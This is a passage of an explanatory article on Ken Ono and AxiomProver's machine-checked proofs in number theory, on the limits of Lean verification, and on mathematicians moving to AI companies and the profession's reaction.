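The count changes with n, but Chen and Gendron conjectured that whether it is even or odd depends only on k. For k = 7, the counts for n = 1 through 5 are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2, all even. For k = 5, the count is always 1.

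The team first gave AxiomProver only the conjecture, with no geometry and no suggested method. It found a connection to Jacobi symbols, a standard tool of number theory that assigns +1 or −1 to suitable pairs of numbers. The connection leads to a function F, a sum of fractions that are each rounded down, and the proof then has two parts:

1. The count equals F(n + 1) − F(n). This is Lemma 2.5 in the paper.
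2. F is even at every odd number that shares no factor with k. At every even number that shares no factor with k, it has the parity that Chen and Gendron predicted. This is Lemma 2.4.

One of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even, so the difference always has the predicted parity.

Lean checked only Lemma 2.5. Lemma 2.4 relies on two nineteenth-century results about Jacobi symbols, which Chen and colleagues chose not to spend time formalizing because they wanted to test whether AxiomProver could discover proofs. The geometric theorems aren't in Lean either. The team is open about this, but at one point describes Lemma 2.5 as equivalent to the number-theoretic content of the conjecture. That overstates the lemma, which doesn't by itself establish whether anything is even or odd. The rest of the proof is short and conventional, and I see no reason to doubt it, but readers have to trust it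 as they would any other paper.

They also print the Lean statement of Lemma 2.5 and explain it for readers who don't know Lean. The statement avoids the trap from the 2 − 3 example by subtracting integers, which allows a negative answer. This makes no difference here because F never decreases, but it lets a reader accept the statement without having to work that out.

Jacobi symbols are textbook material, so a number theorist might have found the same route by hand, but two specialists in the subject had missed it. AxiomProver supplied the kind of last, elusive step that Ono had taken comfort in during the summer of 2025.

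### Ten conjectures about partitions

Ono's next example comes from his own speciality. On 11 May 2026 four mathematicians, Ballantine, Beck, Feigon and Maurischat, posted a paper with ten conjectures about partitions. They turn each partition into a polynomial by multiplying factors of 1 + xⁱ, one for each part i, so that 3 + 1 becomes (1 + x³)(1 + x). Then they add up the reciprocals of these polynomials for all partitions of a number and study the numerator and denominator of the total.

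Chen, Ono and Zhang (2026) report in *Reciprocals of partition polynomials* that they gave AxiomProver each of the ten conjectures as a separate task, and that it proved six. Their paper is dated 19 May, eight days after the conjectures appeared.

According to one of the six, the fraction is in lowest terms once you cancel the factor common to every term in the numerator. If it weren't, the numerator would equal zero at certain complex numbers. Ballantine and her colleagues had already shown that most of the terms equal zero at those points. The new step is to draw the remaining terms as arrows, which all point in the same direction and so can't cancel each other out.

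Of the other four conjectures, three are still open. One is that the numerator can't be factored, and two concern the pattern of the coefficients, such as whether they rise to a peak and then fall. The remaining conjecture, the sixth on the list, was false as printed. It was that, for partitions whose parts are all powers of 2, the square of each coefficient in the numerator is at least the product of its two neighbours. AxiomProver found that this fails for the number 4. The coefficients there are 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18, 18, 10 and 4, and 18 × 18 is less than 18 × 20. The people who posed the conjecture replied that they had meant to exclude 4 and 5. Nobody has proved or disproved the corrected version.

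Six out of ten is a slight overcount, because Ballantine and her colleagues had already noted that two of the six were equivalent. AxiomProver therefore settled five separate questions. Another of the six contained a slip as originally written, and the Axiom authors proved the statement they believed was intended.

Still, it's useful that they reported the failures. AxiomProver succeeded with the questions about common factors and exact values, but it proved nothing about factoring the numerator or the pattern of its coefficients. It would be more useful to see how it failed, but the Axiom Math repository lists input files only for the six it proved.

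### A result from 1947

A number is square-free if no perfect square other than 1 divides it. Adding a digit to the end of a square-free number sometimes gives another square-free number, which can then be extended in the same way. For example, you can extend 5 to 51, but not to 56, which is divisible by 4. Some square-free numbers, such as 231546210170694222, can't be extended because adding any of the ten digits gives a number that isn't square-free.

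In 2024 Miller and colleagues estimated that there are about 52 dead ends per million whole numbers, treating each digit as independent. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* that the true figure is about 1.3 per billion, some 40,000 times smaller. The digits aren't independent because the ten possible extensions of a number differ from one another by at most 9, so a prime square of 49 or more can divide only one of them. A dead end therefore requires many different prime squares to divide the ten extensions at once. AxiomProver found both the exact formula and its proof from a description of the problem in ordinary language.

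Ono and his coauthors posted this as a new result in February 2026. Kannan Soundararajan, another number theorist, then told them that Leon Mirsky had obtained it in 1947. They had assumed that the 2024 paper accurately described what was known, but it didn't mention Mirsky. They added a note explaining the mistake and decided not to submit the paper to a journal.

The Lean proof is still valid. Lean checks whether an argument is correct, but it can't detect whether somebody made the same argument 79 years ago. That takes a literature search, which Ono was already using AI to do in 2025. In this case, a colleague found the earlier paper after the preprint was out.

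The episode is mildly embarrassing for an academic, but the authors handled it well. It makes the paper a somewhat weaker test of AxiomProver, because a problem that someone solved in 1947 is probably easier than one that has remained unsolved since then. The paper still shows that the system can go from a question in English to a formula and a checked proof.

### The journals and the enormous theorem

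In May 2026 Axiom told Axios that five leading journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs. Axiom said it had more under review, eight papers on a public preprint site and six others on the way. Axios didn't name the journals. Ono said the company was concentrating on "journal mathematics", in which a readable paper comes with a machine-checked proof. Peer review complements Lean well because referees are supposed to ask whether a result is new and worth knowing, though they too can overlook a forgotten paper.

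Axiom's work has since become more ambitious. Its *Selected publications* includes an October 2026 proof of a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis for a large class of related functions. The next day, the Fields medalist Manjul Bhargava used it to make progress on another famous problem, Artin's conjecture. The amount of human help varies: AxiomProver developed one result on its own after being asked to improve an existing theorem, while another took weeks of collaboration with people. For several September papers, Lean checked only the new arguments, which assumed earlier published results, so "verified in Lean" again covers only part of the proof.

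The biggest project, which Axiom announced that October, is the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to a claim used in one published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Other proofs of the theorem are sound, so the counterexamples did not invalidate the classification. Axiom's mathematicians developed an alternative based on work from 1976 and formalized it.

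The question of translation comes up here on a much larger scale. To know what Axiom's theorem states, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library written by AI. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof does rule out a faulty definition that leaves a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would exist. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups could still go unnoticed.

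Ono contributed to the project, but apparently not in a leading role. Cureton and colleagues name four core contributors and 27 others, including Ono. They credit eight people in total, including him, with mathematical contributions, but don't specify what he did.

### What his name on a paper shows

The author lists fit Ono's description of his job. The dead-ends paper has 21 authors and lists the kind of work each did. Ono is one of five mathematical contributors. Two of those five also have engineering credits, but Ono does not.

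The papers don't show how much Ono did. Their authors are listed alphabetically, as is usual in mathematics, and nothing identifies who chose the problem, deciphered the Lean code or wrote the text. The partition paper has only three authors and deals with a subject Ono has studied for decades, so he may have contributed more to it, but that is a guess. Axiom also produces research that shows no sign of his involvement. For example, it credits an October paper on the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about halving and tripling numbers, to Kenny Lau.

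The Chen–Gendron paper is the exception, because it records a contribution specific to Ono. Dawei Chen took an unsolved problem to him at a conference. Axiom could hire other people to run AxiomProver, but few of them would have 30 years of acquaintances who might bring them good questions.

His work with the engineers is even harder to assess. If his internal papers have made AxiomProver better, nobody outside the company can separate their effect from that of the engineers' own work.

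## Other mathematicians who joined AI companies, and how the profession reacted

Ono said of his move to industry, "I will not be the last." Less than eight months later, on 23 July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced at a press conference in Philadelphia that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He had just received the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics.

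### Who else went, and why

Tsimerman's reasons mainly concern AI safety and have little to do with proving theorems. He considers safety the most important question of our time and thinks the best place to work on it is inside a company that builds the models, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. In 2025, before his announcement, he co-wrote a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He told Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he wanted to use the publicity from the medal to encourage other people to work on AI safety.

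Not everyone thought this was a good use of Tsimerman's talents. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit pointed out that a Fields medallist has no bigger prize left to win, and that AI has changed the field for anyone competitive. These may be among Tsimerman's motives, but the 2025 paper is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

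BetaKit reports that Tsimerman is leaving the university. Journalists wrote the same about Ono while he was on leave, so the report alone doesn't establish that Tsimerman has resigned.

Ono's prediction was safe, because mathematicians were already moving to AI companies when he did. Mark Sellke, who works on probability, was at OpenAI by the autumn of 2025. Levent Alpöge was at Anthropic by July 2026, when he posted a counterexample, found by the company's model, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. His move supports the prediction only if he joined Anthropic after Ono joined Axiom. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) described mathematicians leaving for OpenAI, Google and several start-ups that specialise in mathematics.

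Tsimerman did not leave for Ono's reasons. Ono joined a company that makes tools for mathematicians, hoping that people would keep the creative part of the work. Tsimerman is "quite confident" that AI will very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

### AI laboratories and proof companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose models, so a mathematician who joins one of them may do something quite different from mathematics, as Tsimerman plans to. Axiom belongs to a smaller group of companies built around proof, among which Quanta also lists Harmonic, Math Inc and Logical Intelligence.

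Vlad Tenev, the founder of the trading app Robinhood, backs Harmonic, and the chip maker Nvidia joined its $120 million funding round in January 2026, as Axios reported. In July, Harmonic began a project with the American Institute of Mathematics to develop an open test for AI models. The first version has more than 50 number theory problems selected by working mathematicians, according to Axios' *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark* (2026). Math Inc's slogan is "Solve math, solve everything".

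The two kinds of company are becoming harder to distinguish, and a checked proof is no longer enough to set Axiom apart. Physics Today listed Google DeepMind among Axiom's competitors in verification, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 came out of Anthropic, a general laboratory. About 42% of the main results in the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came with Lean code, according to *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

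Both kinds of company want mathematics because a computer can check it. One common way to train a model is to have it attempt a problem many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Scoring an essay takes a person, or another model that may be wrong, but a program can score a Lean proof cheaply and as often as the company likes. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement by mathematicians about AI, calls this an "effectively unlimited source of feedback", in a passage that The Next Web quotes. Automatic checking also makes mathematics good for testing models, which is why FrontierMath required answers that a computer could check.

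The industry also has a commercial motive. Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that it sees success in a subject with objective answers as a way to persuade investors that superintelligence is near. That argument holds only if skill at proving theorems carries over to reasoning in general, which the Leiden drafters doubt.

The companies need people who can pick problems worth solving, notice when a formal statement means the wrong thing, and explain the finished proof to others. Running a proof checker doesn't take a professor, but these tasks are close to the job Ono describes. Hiring a well-known mathematician also brings publicity.

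### How many have gone

The available counts are of academics in general or of AI researchers, so they say little about how many mathematicians have left.

The Atlantic found at least 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies in a rough count, according to Ifeng's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The count includes both people who have resigned from their universities and people who may return. It probably leaves out Ono, because Axiom is far too small to be one of the four. The companies have been hiring physicists, philosophers and economists as well as mathematicians. *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review, reports that since May 2026 Google and Anthropic have hired three prominent economics professors, one of them from Ono's university, to study AI's effect on jobs.

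The same Ifeng article summarises a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research that followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Those under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as those over 40. Annual pay for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, so the gap is now about $1.5 million.

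Ono doesn't fit this pattern. He is a number theorist who moved at 57, and he says his salary hardly changed. A study of AI researchers would include few pure mathematicians, because companies had much less use for their skills until recently. So we can't use its pay figures to estimate what a number theorist could expect to earn, or how many were tempted to move.

It also found that about 70% of those who moved to a company were still in industry five years later, which bears on whether Ono will return to Virginia. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects the same of his colleagues who are now on leave at AI laboratories, according to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. He thinks someone who has had a company's computing power will find it hard to go back to students with very little equipment. That applies less to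 a number theorist, who can do a lot with a blackboard, though it applies more if Ono's research has come to depend on AxiomProver.

Mathematics departments are not emptying. According to a June 2026 essay in Boston Review that criticises the industry and names Axiom, the "vast majority of mathematicians go about their routine, and like it". By September, that routine had become much harder to keep up.

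### The talk in Berkeley

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before. An argument about authorship and standards began at once. Howlett describes the solution as the work of mathematicians using an "opaque combination" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

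Two days later Ono gave a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, to about 150 students, postdocs and professors. Jordana Cepelewicz, a mathematics editor, attended and described the talk in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Ono told the students, "You need to brace," and said they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist", or that would be very different from what they expected.

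The audience was angry. People whispered and exchanged glances, and Ono couldn't get through a slide without more questions. One student told him, "I'm not entirely sure what our takeaway is supposed to be." Ono said mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid the bleak future the students imagined. Another student, hands trembling, asked, "What are you doing? What is your 'very best'?"

Cepelewicz doesn't record his answer. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, wanted to know what he had said. Cole (2026), in *Openai Math jolts Berkeley as Ken Ono warns students*, adds that questions kept the session going for more than two hours beyond its planned 50 minutes, and that many students stayed afterwards to console one another. Her article is a short rewrite of the Quanta essay, so it isn't independent evidence. But if the session was that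 long, Ono must have said a great deal that nobody has published, and it would be unfair to conclude that he had no answer.

The student's question was personally difficult for Ono. Axiom had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but he was warning students about a kind of technology he had left their profession to help build.

He had sounded much calmer in April, when he told Physics Today that he had come to see that "this is not the end of mathematics". He said that treating manual trades such as plumbing as the only safe careers was "giving up on our young people". He did want urgent change, but he was telling university presidents and provosts to rethink the curriculum, whereas in Berkeley he was speaking to the people who would be affected.

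Within those five months, AI had disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and OpenAI had announced solutions to ten other major open problems. Other experts revised their views just as sharply. In *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad 2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon recalls that in January he was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November he was saying that AI had "suddenly" become very good at proving theorems and that everyone was anxious.

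Ono's forecast was not unusual. When a high-school reporter asked the prizewinners in Philadelphia what they would tell worried students, Tsimerman said of the profession, "I don't think it'll exist the way it exists right now." Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same time, disagreed and expected AI to help mathematicians without replacing them.

Others have given students more guidance, though they can't promise anyone a job. In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) replied to an undergraduate who had hoped for an academic career and was now at a loss. His short answer was "Keep calm and carry on studying math", which is much easier to act on than "brace". Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, offered students advice at Harvard in November and called the future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

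### Objections to the companies, and the replies

Mathematicians had been organising against the influence of AI companies for months before the Berkeley talk. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a group of 16 researchers spent eight months writing the Leiden Declaration, which they published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, which oversees the Fields Medal, endorsed it, and hundreds of people soon signed. Ars Technica's *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* sets out its five warnings:

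- AI produces plausible but wrong arguments, which reviewers struggle to tell from correct proofs.
- Models often fail to credit the people whose work they draw on, and some companies trained them on material they had no right to use.
- Universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. Researchers who can't get access to it, or don't want to use it, would lose out.
- Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can examine them.
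- Company involvement threatens the independence of mathematics. With university budgets under pressure, researchers may accept "asymmetric terms" and turn to questions that happen to suit AI.

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia, put the objection more bluntly, calling commercial logic "antithetical to the values of mathematics".

On 11 September, the day after Ono's talk, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

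Solving problems can harm a subject, and this has happened without AI. Understanding AI retells a story from William Thurston, a leading geometer of the last century. Early in his career he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He was much less successful at explaining his ideas, and the field died as other mathematicians abandoned it. AI could do the same on a larger scale. Justin Solomon of MIT admitted he gave up near the beginning of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

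The declaration and the medallists' statement address the industry as a whole rather than Ono, but his views amount to a reply to some of their points.

He told Physics Today that he wants verification to give "absolute confidence" in whether a mathematical statement is correct, and that he isn't proposing to remove humans from the judging. "Absolute" goes too far, since someone still has to check the translation into Lean, but OpenAI's October release supports his case. Lean would have rejected the faulty step that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. One manuscript used +1 where its own conventions required −1, and the other two depended on it.

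Verification doesn't resolve the medallists' concern, though, because Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands. Tao had warned in July that mathematics was very close to having a major result of that kind. Axiom addresses the concern better by publishing a readable paper with the Lean code, at least for short proofs.

Ono also argues that AI makes it easier to enter an unfamiliar field. One sleepless night he asked a language model who at Stanford combined mathematics and neuroscience. An hour later he was reading about brain cells that help us navigate and are arranged in a kind of hexagonal lattice, a structure he had studied for years as a number theorist. He has since moved on to the textbooks. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that he used to face 500 pages of textbook without knowing whether they would be relevant, and that AI now points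 him to the parts he needs. This benefit is real and reaches people with less status than Ono, but Neckrasov pays $200 a month for his tools, which illustrates the declaration's point about access.

Tsimerman, by contrast, doesn't defend the industry. He welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the means to pause or slow AI development in the United States. He thinks the danger from AI is serious and that he can do more about it from the inside. Whether he can depends on how much influence OpenAI gives him, and it's too early to know.

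On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to the rise of AI. It will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities in which researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged $5 million, though 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's share includes computing power and access to Claude as well as cash.

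The foundation decides who gets the awards, which gives reviewers some protection from the companies whose work they will judge. But the sum is small. Axiom alone raised more than 13 times as much in March. The arrangement also leaves mathematicians to deal with releases they had no say in. The Association for Human Mathematics objected, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

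The Chicago number theorist Frank Calegari shares much of that irritation. He says OpenAI's papers contain some tremendous ideas but are "atrociously written" and break the profession's rules on giving credit. But Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, argues that mathematicians have little control over trillion-dollar companies and should focus instead on whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students, where they have much more.
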